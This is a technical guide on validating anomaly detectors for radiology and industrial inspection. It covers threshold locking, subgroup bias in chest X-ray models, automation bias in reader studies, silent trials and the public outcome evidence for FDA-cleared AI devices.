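People sometimes can't agree on how much weight to give a miss, especially one that could kill someone. The team can instead set the lowest acceptable sensitivity for each dangerous abnormality and the largest number of false alarms the staff can handle. If no threshold satisfies both, the site shouldn't use the detector for that purpose.

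### Locking the threshold before the final test

The team has to choose the threshold on the tuning images and fix it before the final test. Suppose it lowers the threshold until the detector catches all 20 abnormal cases in the test set, then reports a sensitivity of 100%. A new abnormal case has a 1 in 21 chance of scoring lower than all 20, so the expected sensitivity is about 95%. The 95% lower bound on sensitivity is 86% (0.05^(1/20)). Adjusting the threshold to avoid false alarms on the test images would likewise make the reported false-positive rate too low.

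Aidoc kept its test scans away from the developers and set its performance goals in advance. The FDA does not say in its summary which scans Aidoc used to choose the four alternative thresholds. If Aidoc used the test scans, the results for those thresholds are somewhat optimistic, and a hospital that wants to use one should check it on its own cases.

The locked version has to include the chip as well as the phrases and preprocessing, because a score of 0.6 can mean something different after a developer compresses the model for other hardware. The team should also record the tuning images and the reasons for its choice.

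If each site sets its own threshold from local images, the thresholds will differ, so the team has to lock the procedure for setting them. The procedure should state how many normal images the site collects, over what period, who confirms that they are normal, which score becomes the threshold, and when the site must repeat the process after release. The final test has to include the whole procedure, preferably at several sites and with several separate sets of normal images at each. In Deng's screen-printing test, a team that tried only one set could have reported a sensitivity of 88% or 45% for the same detector, depending on the set.

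## Checking performance in subgroups

A detector can meet its overall sensitivity target and still miss far more abnormalities in women than in men, or in castings from one supplier than in those from another. The team therefore has to measure sensitivity and specificity again within groups of patients or parts, using the locked threshold.

### Equal AUROC, unequal errors

Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.95 in each of two equally large groups of patients. In both groups, the scores of healthy and sick people follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. But scores in group B are half a standard deviation lower than in group A, for healthy and sick people alike. The hospital uses a single threshold for both groups, which flags 5% of the healthy people in group A.

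| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC within the group | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 57% |
| False-positive rate | 5.0% | 1.6% |

The detector is much more likely to miss sick people in group B, even though it ranks patients equally well in both groups. The pooled AUROC is 0.945, so it doesn't reveal the problem either.

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, a trained network that recognised X-rays with no finding had an AUROC of 0.87 for White patients and 0.88 for both Asian and Black patients. These similar AUROCs alone can't rule out different miss rates at a shared threshold.

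Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2024), in *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*, proposed a measure that reveals the offset. Their subgroup AUROC is the probability that a random abnormal case from the whole population scores higher than a random normal case from one group. In the example, it is 0.93 for group A and 0.96 for group B. The value is lower for group A because healthy people in that group have higher scores, which also give them more false alarms.

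Group B looks better off on this measure, although its sick patients are the ones the detector misses. The team should therefore also calculate the reverse, comparing abnormal cases from each group with normal cases from everyone. That gives 0.96 for group A and 0.93 for group B. Neither measure replaces the error rates at the threshold the hospital will use.

A patient's age and body size can shift anomaly scores, as can the scanner. Healthy older people have more calcium deposits, worn joints and old fractures than younger people, and a detector may flag any of these as anomalous. X-ray images of larger patients tend to be noisier because less radiation gets through the body. A different scanner can raise or lower every score.

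Disease stage, by contrast, can cause a real difference in AUROC. An early tumour may score lower than an advanced one while healthy people's scores stay the same, which lowers the AUROC for early disease.

Stage can also explain a gap in sensitivity between other groups. Suppose a detector catches 90% of advanced tumours and 50% of early ones in both men and women. If 80% of the men's tumours are advanced but only 40% of the women's, its sensitivity is 82% for men and 66% for women. Comparing men and women at the same stage would help the team find the cause, but the detector would still miss 34% of the women's tumours and 18% of the men's.

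### Evidence from chest X-rays

In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero, a version of CLIP further trained on chest X-rays and their reports. CheXzero compares an X-ray with phrases such as "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia". Researchers call it zero-shot because its developers used no disease labels, but it isn't zero-shot in the strict sense because they trained it on images of the target organ.

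On 666 X-rays from Stanford, CheXzero matched or beat three radiologists, with AUROCs of 0.917 for an enlarged central chest, 0.938 for fluid around the lungs and 0.919 for lung opacity. Yang and colleagues chose the threshold that maximized the sum of sensitivity and specificity on separate validation images. For all three findings, the model's miss rates varied more by sex, age and race than the radiologists' did. The contrast with the radiologists was especially large for combined groups, such as Black women compared with White men.

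The comparison with radiologists is weaker than it looks. Yang and colleagues averaged the three radiologists' results, which cancels some of their random errors and can make the radiologists' gaps between subgroups look smaller. The reported P values, as low as 10⁻²⁰⁶, are too extreme for 666 images. They probably come from comparing 1,000 random resamples of the same images, a method that can make almost any difference look highly significant.

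The researchers had far more data from MIMIC, a collection of over 350,000 X-rays from a Boston hospital. They used it to examine the answer "no finding", which is the closest equivalent to an anomaly detector passing an image. CheXzero wrongly gave this answer for sick patients more often if they were female, Black or aged 18 to 40, and more often still if they were both Black and female. The error rate was about 20 percentage points higher for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80.

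Groups with more of these misses generally had fewer false alarms. An offset in the scores would produce this pattern, as it does for groups A and B. CheXzero's developers trained it on MIMIC, but Yang and colleagues found similar gaps in collections from other hospitals.

They also tested 48 findings in PadChest, a Spanish collection. Miss rates differed by more than 5 percentage points between men and women for 31 findings, and by more than 20 points between the youngest adults and the over-80s for 45. Chance can't easily explain the age differences, but it could explain many of the sex differences. If a finding had 51 cases from each sex and a true miss rate of 30% in both, the measured rates would differ by more than 5 points over half the time.

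The largest gap between men and women, 24.1 points for multiple nodules, was measured on only 102 cases. Yang and colleagues give a 95% interval of 22.5 to 26.0 points. If half the cases were women, a standard 95% interval would be much wider, extending 12 to 19 points on either side of the gap, depending on the miss rates.

One possible cause is that CheXzero's image vectors contain information about the patient's sex and race. A simple classifier using those vectors identified sex with an AUROC of 0.92 and Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78. Radiologists looking at the same 480 X-rays did little better than chance on race. The model could be using race when it detects disease, but these results don't show that it does.

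### Normal images and example images

Meissen and colleagues had already found performance gaps between subgroups in detectors that learn only from healthy X-rays. They trained 1,560 models, varying each group's share of a fixed number of training images from 0% to 100%. As a group's share rose, its subgroup AUROC rose almost linearly for sex (correlation 0.98) and age (0.97), but much less consistently for race (0.68).

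Balancing the training data by sex did not equalize performance. With a balanced training set from one US hospital, the subgroup AUROC was 0.71 for men and 0.60 for women. Results were most equal when the training set contained no men, and in two other collections they were most equal when women made up 70% and 80% of the training images. In a test on the Boston hospital's patients, the gap between men and women was about twice as large among older patients (0.085) as among younger ones (0.042).

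A strictly zero-shot detector has no set of healthy training images to rebalance, and the demographics of the people in its pretraining images are usually unknown. A site that adds reference images must choose whose images to include. If a hospital supplies four normal scans, all from young men, healthy older women may look anomalous by comparison. The hospital should repeat its subgroup tests with several sets of reference images.

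In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) studied how example images affect three general chat models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are older models, and the examples came with correct answers, so the test was few-shot. When one group had a larger share of positive examples, most models gave more positive answers for new patients from that group. The difference reached about 30 percentage points between light and dark skin for skin cancer, and about 10 points between men and women for a collapsed lung.

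With no example images, GPT-4o predicted cancer about equally often in light and dark skin. With examples, it predicted cancer about 10 percentage points more often in dark skin, even though the examples had the same cancer rate in both groups. The examples improved its F1 for dark skin and lowered it for light skin, whichever skin tone they showed. The test set had only 13 cancers in each group, so these results don't reliably estimate the effect of example images, but they are a reason to test for it.

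### Newer results and small gaps

Some newer models show few differences between subgroups with the right prompt. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* analysed 123,552 answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 286 diagnostic cases, each presented with eight combinations of race and sex. There were ten significant differences in accuracy with a basic prompt and none when the models were asked to reason step by step.

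That is encouraging, but the test only measures how a description of the patient affects a model's output. A model could be unaffected by the word "female" and still be less accurate on women's scans.

In *Multi Anatomy X-Ray Foundation Model*, Singla, Koos and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on features from several foundation models, using X-rays from men, women or both. With DINOv2, a general image model, the sex of the patients in the training data made no significant difference to results for either sex, though the researchers acknowledge that their test sets were small. DINOv2 also had the lowest median AUROC of the models, and a detector can perform similarly across groups because it performs poorly in all of them.

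Differences in prevalence between subgroups can make performance gaps look larger or smaller than they are. *From Detection to Mitigation* (Mottez, Fay and colleagues, 2025) measured a trained chest X-ray model with AUPRC, which summarises positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity. The gaps were 1.6 points by sex, 4.1 by age and 8.7 by race. But AUPRC tends to rise with prevalence, and in this dataset prevalence differed by age and race but was similar for men and women.

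For example, 18.3% of X-rays from Black patients showed an enlarged heart, compared with 11.5% of those from White patients. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both groups would have a positive predictive value of 67% for Black patients and 54% for White patients. Part of the racial gap may therefore reflect differences in how common the diseases were. Comparing sensitivity and specificity avoids this problem.

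The reference standard can also be less reliable in some groups. Mottez and colleagues found similar disagreement among radiologists for men (9.3%) and women (9.6%), and concluded that label errors were probably not a major cause of the gaps. However, 276 of their 327 patients were White and 51 were Asian, so this check doesn't cover Black patients.

### How little a small group can establish

Aidoc's triage software had an AUROC of at least 0.974 for each of its eleven findings, and it detected 138 of 140 kidney injuries. According to the FDA summary, 36 of the injured patients were women, 100 were men, and the sex of the other four was unknown. The summary doesn't give the sex of the two patients whose injuries the software missed.

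If both missed injuries were in women, the software detected 34 of the 36 injuries in women, a sensitivity of 94.4% (exact 95% confidence interval 81.3% to 99.3%). If neither was, it detected all 36, but the interval would run from 90.3% to 100%, so the software could still miss nearly one injured woman in ten.

The less favourable result wouldn't establish a sex difference either. If two misses fell at random among the 136 patients of known sex, there would be about a 7% chance that both were in women. Aidoc could estimate an average difference more precisely by combining all eleven findings, which have 703 positive results in women and 857 in men. At the software's overall sensitivity of about 97%, the margin of error would be roughly 1.7 percentage points, or somewhat more because Aidoc reused scans. But a small average difference could hide a large one for kidney injuries.

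The kidney test set is also imbalanced by sex. Men made up 74% of the positive cases of known sex but only 39% of the negative ones. A detector that recognised only the patient's sex would have an AUROC of 0.67 on it. This can't explain Aidoc's 0.998, but it could make a weak zero-shot detector look useful. A team can avoid the problem by making the proportion of men similar in the normal and abnormal cases.

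Before collecting images, the team can estimate how many abnormal cases it needs in each group to detect a difference between two sensitivities, s₁ and s₂:

n ≈ 7.84 × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] / (s₁ − s₂)²

The constant 7.84 gives an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Distinguishing 95% from 85% takes about 137 abnormal cases per group, and distinguishing 95% from 90% takes about 430. If 1% of patients have the abnormality and a group makes up 10% of patients, the hospital would need about 137,000 consecutive patients to find 137 cases in that group. In practice, the hospital has to search for extra cases from smaller groups.

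Dividing patients by several characteristics at once soon leaves very few abnormal cases in each group. Two sexes, four age bands, four racial groups and four scanner makers make 128 combinations, so 140 abnormal cases would average about one per combination. Testing many groups also produces false discoveries. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level and no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%.

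The team should choose a few groups in advance, based on known risks, and set a minimum sensitivity for each. It should report the number of cases and the confidence interval for every group, including those with too few cases to show whether the detector meets the minimum. A finding of "no significant difference" between groups means little unless the team also reports the largest difference consistent with the data.

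### What the FDA sees and the public doesn't

Aidoc's public summary counts cases by sex, scanner maker and slice thickness but doesn't report performance by any of them. For kidney injuries, it lists 101 scans from GE machines and 52 from Siemens without stating how many showed an injury, so a hospital with Siemens scanners can't even tell how many positive cases came from Siemens machines. The summary gives only averages and ranges for age, and no figures for race or body size.

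Aidoc may still have done the analysis. The special controls require enough cases for it, and the FDA can examine much more than it publishes. In their preprint *Rigor and transparency in FDA authorization of AI-enabled medical devices*, Abdul Rahman Diab and William Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute distinguish rigour, the quality of a study, from transparency, public access to its results. They argue that critics sometimes infer poor validation from poor disclosure.

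Diab and Lotter, who have worked on FDA-cleared devices, published their analysis in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in 2025. Carey reports in *U.S. FDA may need to clarify SaMD validation standards* that, in their experience, the FDA expects test data from several clinical sites not involved in training, with patients who represent the intended population. Diab and Lotter recommend mandatory reporting checklists for public summaries and an independent database for performance testing. Lotter also told Carey that companies disclose less when they modify a device and resubmit it.

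*Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 519 FDA summaries and found sparse, fragmented reporting on fairness and other aspects of trustworthiness. That is good evidence of poor transparency, but a survey of public documents can't establish how many companies ran subgroup tests and kept the results private.

Disclosure is also poor in Japan. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no performance figures by age, sex or ethnicity for any of 20 approved products, and results by scanner maker for three. One lung-nodule detector had a sensitivity of 65% on GE scanners and 69% on Canon scanners, and its false alarms ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 per patient across makers. A radiology department that relied on the average could face more false alarms than it planned for.

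A hospital can ask the vendor for the unpublished tables, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. It should ask for the number of detected and missed cases in each group, not just percentages. If the vendor can't provide them, the hospital has to treat performance in those groups as unknown and test it locally.

### Suppliers, alloys and surface finishes

In a factory, the subgroups are parts that differ by supplier, alloy, shape or surface finish. Rough castings may get higher anomaly scores than polished ones even when neither has a defect. A curved part can cast shadows that look like dents, and a coarse-grained alloy scatters ultrasound, which can hide the echo from a crack.

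Suppose a detector finds 98% of flaws in parts from an established supplier but only 70% in parts from a new one. If 90% of the flaws in a trial are in the established supplier's parts, overall sensitivity is 95.2%. That seems acceptable, but if the factory later buys only from the new supplier, the detector will miss 30% of flaws even though neither the software nor the threshold has changed.

Inspection engineers can investigate performance gaps between subgroups more easily than hospitals can, because they can put the same artificial flaw into samples of each alloy and surface finish and compare the scores directly. They still need enough real flaws to check the results, and a separate estimate of the probability of detection for each important group.

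The factory also usually knows a part's supplier, alloy and finish before inspection. It can record these with every image and apply different limits to different parts without the ethical problems of doing the same to patients.

### Remedies and their drawbacks

Extra training data helps most when developers choose it for the group that needs it. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* reports that changing a chest X-ray dataset this way reduced the gap in miss rates between Black patients on Medicaid and White patients by 33% and the gap in false-positive rates by 69%.

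Adding people from the smallest group to the training data may not work, as Meissen and colleagues showed with balanced training sets. In *FairLLaVA*, Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026) found that several models that write X-ray reports did worse for White patients, the largest group in the data. They also warn that giving some groups more weight in training often improves results for one group while worsening them for another. In *Improving model fairness in image-based computer-aided diagnosis*, one method narrowed the racial gap in detecting COVID-19 but lowered AUROC.

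If the team fine-tunes a zero-shot detector on labelled scans of the target organ, it is no longer zero-shot, and they have to validate it again from the beginning. Collecting more test data avoids this, but it only measures the performance gap and doesn't reduce it.

Lowering group B's threshold by half a standard deviation would give both groups a sensitivity of 75% and a false-positive rate of 5%, because the groups' scores differ only by an offset. If the detector ranks patients less well in one group, a separate threshold can equalise the miss rate or the false-positive rate, but generally not both.

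Meissen and colleagues object that hospitals often don't know which group a patient belongs to, and that the number of thresholds multiplies when groups overlap. Two sexes, four age bands and four racial groups would need 32 thresholds. Each threshold needs at least 59 confirmed normal images for a false-positive limit of 5%, so the hospital would need 1,888 images in total. Some combinations of groups would be too rare to supply 59.

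*Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (2024) mentions thresholds that flag the same proportion of each group. In medicine, this would be a poor target if one group is sicker, because it would mean extra misses in that group or extra false alarms in the other.

A threshold based on race raises further ethical and legal objections, since race is a crude stand-in for whatever changes the image. If scanner settings or body size cause the offset, the hospital should base the threshold on those. In a related approach, Yang and colleagues added the patient's group to the prompt, as in "The female patient has pneumonia". This reduced the gaps for lung opacity and "no finding" but not for pneumonia.

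A hospital can avoid using group membership by lowering the threshold for everyone. In the example, that would raise group B's sensitivity to 75% and group A's to 88%. But group A's false-positive rate would rise from 5% to nearly 13%, so the hospital would need enough staff to check the extra flags.

If the detector fails in children or on one make of scanner, the manufacturer can exclude those cases from its intended use. The software can enforce this restriction if the image file records the patient's age and the scanner. A restriction based on disease stage is much harder to enforce, because clinicians may not know the stage until after the diagnosis.

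Excluding a group of patients from use of the detector protects them from its errors but also denies them its benefits. Triage software can even make excluded patients wait longer than before, by moving other patients' scans to the front of the queue. A hospital that excludes a group therefore has to measure that group's waiting times and may need to reserve time for reading its scans.

Factories can use this remedy more freely. If the detector hasn't passed the test on parts from a new supplier, the factory can send those parts to its existing inspection until it has found enough flaws to run the test.

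## Testing the detector with clinicians and inspectors

An accurate detector doesn't necessarily make patients or equipment safer, because a person usually makes the final decision. A radiologist may dismiss a correct flag, or look less carefully at a scan the detector didn't flag.

Suppose radiologists working alone find 80% of abnormalities. With a detector running, they find 90% of the abnormalities it flags, but only 60% of those it misses, because the lack of a flag reassures them (the numbers are invented). If the detector's sensitivity is *s*, the radiologists' sensitivity with the detector is:

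0.9 × s + 0.6 × (1 − s)

With a detector that catches 90% of abnormalities, the radiologists find 87%, which is better than working alone. With one that catches 50%, they find only 75%, which is worse. In general, the detector improves sensitivity only if:

s > (h − m) / (f − m)

Here *h* is the readers' sensitivity without the detector, *f* is their sensitivity on cases it flags, and *m* is their sensitivity on cases it misses. In the example, the detector must catch more than two-thirds of abnormalities to help. The formula assumes that readers working alone would do equally well on both kinds of case.

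Inspectors also benefit less from a detector used as a second look if they search less carefully because of it. Tests on stored images can measure *s*, but the team has to watch people use the detector to measure *f* and *m*.

### Reader studies

In a multi-reader study, the readings with and without the detector are usually weeks apart so that the clinicians forget the images. Researchers compare each clinician's sensitivity, specificity and reading time in the two conditions. Half the clinicians should start with the detector, because otherwise the effect of practice can look like an effect of the detector.

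The main resource these tests require is the readers' time. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays four times each, for 2,160 readings in total. At two minutes per reading, that would take 72 hours.

Adding cases can't make up for having too few readers. If a detector's benefit varies between readers with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, the average over five readers has a standard error of at least 2.7 points (6/√5), however many cases they read. With 16 readers, the minimum falls to 1.5 points.

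The study also needs enough cases that the detector gets wrong. A detector with 95% sensitivity misses only about five of 100 abnormal cases, which is too few to estimate *m*. The team can add more misses and then use the formula to weight the results by the detector's true sensitivity. But if the detector is wrong too often during the study, readers may learn to distrust it.

Reader studies can't reproduce the pressure of a busy shift, and the readers know that no patient will suffer from their mistakes. Often about half the cases in these studies are abnormal, far more than in routine work. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that a reading list with extra cancers may shift a radiologist's operating point. Triage software could have the same effect in daily use, because disease is more common in the scans it flags than in the rest.

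### How wrong flags change decisions

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept automated advice and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. For each mammogram, a supposed AI system suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

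*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans, with and without AI marks. The table gives their results on scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Brain scans rated unremarkable, false AI mark |
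|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Part of the drop in accuracy may come from losing the help of a correct suggestion, because the comparison is with correctly aided reading rather than unaided reading. The brain scan percentages are based on only 30 readings per group, so wrong suggestions may affect very experienced readers more than those percentages indicate.

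Bernstein and colleagues did include unaided reading. They asked radiologists whether each patient needed a follow-up CT, and showed them invented AI results that were wrong for 12 of the 90 X-rays. One radiologist guessed that the researchers were studying the readers' behaviour and was excluded, leaving five. On the four X-rays that showed lung cancer but were labelled "Normal", the radiologists' miss rate rose from 2.7% unaided to 33.0%. On the eight cancer-free X-rays labelled "Abnormal", their false-positive rate rose from 51.4% to 86.0%.

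The first of these results matters most for triage software. If radiologists search unflagged scans less carefully, the usual reassurance that they will read every scan is weaker. However, the estimate comes from five people and four cancers, and its 95% interval runs from 21.5% to 46.9%.

Record-keeping also seemed to affect the false-positive rate, which was 80.5% when the radiologists believed the hospital would delete the AI results and 86.0% when they believed it would keep them. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the AI feels legally safer when a disagreement would be on record.

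Other studies found smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people reading X-rays became 13.4 percentage points more accurate after seeing correct AI feedback and 4.8 points less accurate after seeing incorrect feedback, so the AI would raise overall accuracy if it were right more than about 26% of the time. But a gain in overall accuracy can hide a dangerous loss, as it did for students, who gained 4.4 points across all images but lost 3.4 points on those that showed disease.

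In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their estimate to the AI's side of a 25% cut-off. The switch corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one 38 times. A split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time if good and bad switches were equally likely and independent, so the result doesn't establish that the advice did net harm. Time pressure didn't make bad switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

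*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The four studies without it all had experts do tasks from their own jobs, while five of the nine with it used online workers who had little stake in the answer. The mammogram experiment is a reason not to rely on expertise alone, but a hospital's own radiologists may resist bad advice better than the most alarming figures suggest.

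People can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice. Five radiology societies warn of this "algorithmic aversion" in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*. It is a particular risk for detectors whose flags are mostly false alarms.

None of these experiments tested inspectors looking for cracks, but research on other kinds of monitoring gives reason for concern. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people in aviation and task monitoring overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag and act on its incorrect advice. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who labelled data with AI help, participants corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra effort.

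A plant could easily lead inspectors to accept too many of the detector's flags by accident. This will probably happen if an inspector can accept a flag with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it. Requiring similar work for both answers would reduce the pressure to accept. The plant can then measure automation bias directly by adding parts with known flaws, including some that the detector misses, to an inspector's ordinary work. It must label and count these parts so that none ends up in an aircraft.

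### Flags that don't name a finding

When triage software flags a head CT for bleeding, the radiologist can check the flag fairly quickly, because they know what fresh blood looks like and where it collects. A flag that reads only "abnormal" is harder to reject, because the radiologist would have to rule out every possible abnormality.

Radiologists can also easily accept such a flag for the wrong reason. Many older patients have an old stroke or a harmless cyst. A radiologist who finds a cyst may assume it caused the flag and stop searching, when the detector had responded to a small tumour. The hospital would then record the flag as checked and explained.

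The false marks in the aneurysm study illustrate the difference. Some were on harmless variations in artery shape, such as an artery that divides and rejoins. An experienced reader can recognise the variation and conclude that there is no aneurysm. A mark that meant only "abnormal" would arguably have been correct, and the reader would have had to decide whether the variation mattered.

Bernstein and colleagues provide the closest experimental evidence, because their AI gave only the label "Normal" or "Abnormal". In one session, the radiologists also saw a box around the suspicious area on each X-ray labelled abnormal. They missed 20.7% of the cancers that the AI had labelled normal in that session, compared with 33.0% without boxes. These X-rays had no box themselves, and the researchers suggest that the boxes saved effort on other X-rays, which left the radiologists more able to search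 carefully. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The boxes also gave only a location and did not name a finding.

Specific advice can also mislead. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists received an exact BI-RADS category and still followed many wrong suggestions. Naming a finding might also narrow the search, so that a radiologist alerted to a bleed rules it out and overlooks a fracture. A flag that names no finding could prompt a fuller search.

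In a direct test, the team would show readers the same cases and flags in three forms: the word "abnormal" alone, the word with a marked region, and the region with a named finding. The team would measure how often readers rejected false flags, how long they took, and whether they identified the abnormality that had raised the score. Until someone runs this test, a site that uses unnamed flags should ask readers to write down what they think caused each flag, and count a flag as successful only if the reader found the real abnormality. A heat map can't establish what caused a flag, because it may have little to do with the detector's decision.

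### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the detector runs on live data but the people making decisions don't see its outputs. The trial can reveal problems in routine data that don't show up in a carefully prepared test set. It can't measure how flags affect the people making decisions, so it complements a reader study but doesn't replace it.

Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, describe how they caught a serious failure in a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. The model was trained on labelled kidneys, so it was not zero-shot. Its AUROC was 0.90 on held-out images from the original dataset but fell to 0.50 in a silent trial with 150 new patients, where the model flagged every kidney.

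The team first suspected differences in the patients' ages and in which kidney was affected. Adding this information to the model raised AUROC only to 0.51. They then noticed that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs before analysis raised the image-only model's AUROC to 0.84.

Kwong and colleagues found in their first silent trial that the model flagged everything. Without that trial, clinicians would have been the first to discover this. Because the researchers had used the first trial to find the fault, they needed new patients to check the repair. They retrained the model with the first trial's data and ran a second silent trial with 202 patients, in which AUROC was 0.92, sensitivity 99% and specificity 52%.

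A silent trial costs much less than a randomised trial, but measuring sensitivity takes time. Suppose a hospital does 100 scans a day and 1% show a serious abnormality. After 30 days, it has 2,970 scans without one, enough to estimate a specificity of 95% to within about one percentage point. It has only 30 scans with one. If the detector flags 27 of them, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 73% to 98%.

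Someone also has to establish which patients were truly abnormal. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* examined 75 such trials published from 2015 to 2025. Most reported AUROC or similar measures, but far fewer reported checking the outputs against the clinical truth at the site. The trials also reported relatively little about how people would use the software. No formal guidelines for silent trials existed in February 2026, when Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reported the review, but an international project called CANAIRI is writing some.

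The team needs a rule for what to do if the hidden output suggests that a clinician missed something dangerous. A radiologist outside the trial could review high-scoring scans after the normal report is complete, and contact the patient's doctor if they find something missing from the report. This protects patients, and the team can use the time of each review to check whether the clinical decision came first.

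As *High Time for Pathology AI* points out, a silent trial can't directly establish that a tool saves staff time. It can suggest that the tool might, but confirming this requires staff to use it.

### Prospective studies and randomised trials

The next step is a prospective study in which clinicians see the flags while treating patients. It can begin with a few users and measure how often they change their minds, how long they take, and what goes wrong. The study requires training, technical support and close supervision, because the detector can now affect patients.

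A before-and-after comparison is easy to run but can mislead. If a hospital hires two radiologists in the month it installs triage software, scans will probably reach a radiologist sooner whether or not the software works. A randomised trial avoids this by assigning the detector at random to patients, radiologists or hospitals.

If individual patients are randomised, the same radiologist reads some scans with flags and some without, and habits formed with the detector may affect how they read the scans without flags. Randomising whole hospitals avoids that problem but requires more patients, because patients at one hospital tend to have similar outcomes. The correction for several slices from one patient applies here too. With 200 patients per hospital and a correlation of only 0.01 between their outcomes, the trial needs about three times as many patients as one that randomises individuals.

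Trials that measure deaths may need to be very large. Suppose 10% of patients die without the detector. With 1,000 patients in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the detector cuts deaths to about 6.5%. Detecting a fall to 9% would take roughly 13,500 patients per group. Triage software that saves a few minutes is unlikely to prevent a third of deaths, so a trial may have to measure time to treatment or disability instead.

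A manufacturer may replace its software before a large trial of it ends. In industry, waiting for cracks to cause accidents would be neither practical nor acceptable, so an inspection trial has to measure how many known flaws inspectors find. Engineers then have to work out the effect on safety from that number.

### How many cleared devices have outcome evidence?

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) in MIT Critical Data, a health data research group, counted the public evidence for every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025. They searched PubMed, an index of medical research, for the devices' names together with words such as "mortality". They also collected links to registered trials from the FDA's device summaries and looked for publications from those trials.

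| Public evidence | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Patient-centred outcome | 3 | 0.2% |

In 28 of the 34 trials, the main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure, rather than a patient-centred outcome such as death, serious illness or the ability to live independently. Only three of the trials were in radiology, although it had 1,059 of the devices.

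Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three stages of evidence. Before clearance, manufacturers would test devices on stored data from diverse patients and report the patients' demographics. Around the time of clearance, they would run prospective studies with at least 500 patients in normal clinical work. After clearance, they would run trials with at least 2,000 patients across several centres, measuring patient outcomes and comparing subgroups chosen in advance.

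The order of the stages is sensible, but neither number suits every device. The researchers defend the figure of 500 by noting that 73.5% of the trials they found were smaller, but the size of existing trials doesn't establish how many patients a study needs. A trial of 2,000 could also be far too small. If 2% of people having a head CT had a bleed, only about 20 patients in each group could benefit from an alert for bleeding.

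The count probably understates the evidence. A summary written before clearance can't include a trial that starts afterward, and manufacturers may hold unpublished studies. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed such studies and that they did not compare these devices with ones that don't use AI. However, the term "registered prospective trial" in their abstract is slightly generous, because they classify four of the 34 as retrospective.

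They also accept that missing public evidence doesn't prove that the FDA reviewed the devices poorly. They told AuntMinnie for *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* that the agency has sources of safety information that clinicians can't read. But unpublished accuracy data wouldn't show whether patients do better, and 510(k) clearance doesn't require evidence that they do. A hospital can therefore reasonably trust that the FDA examined a device's accuracy and still not know whether the device will help its patients.

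Cajas Ordóñez suggests that buyers ask vendors for the trial's registration number and main outcome, whether its patients resemble the buyer's own, and whom it excluded. Most vendors will have no such trial, so the buyer has to decide whether accuracy tests and a reader study are enough for the intended use.

### Reporting standards

Buyers can use published checklists to find gaps in a vendor's evidence. STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, including tests of the software alone. DECIDE-AI covers early studies in which clinicians use the software, and has items on the setting, the users, their interaction with the AI and any safety problems. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* argues that this helps keep readers from treating a study as evidence of benefit just because it was prospective.

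SPIRIT-AI applies to the protocol of a randomised trial, and CONSORT-AI applies to the report of its results. Researchers should describe the software version, the inputs it needs, how people used it, and how they handled its errors. For a zero-shot detector, researchers should also state whether readers saw a score, a region or only a flag.

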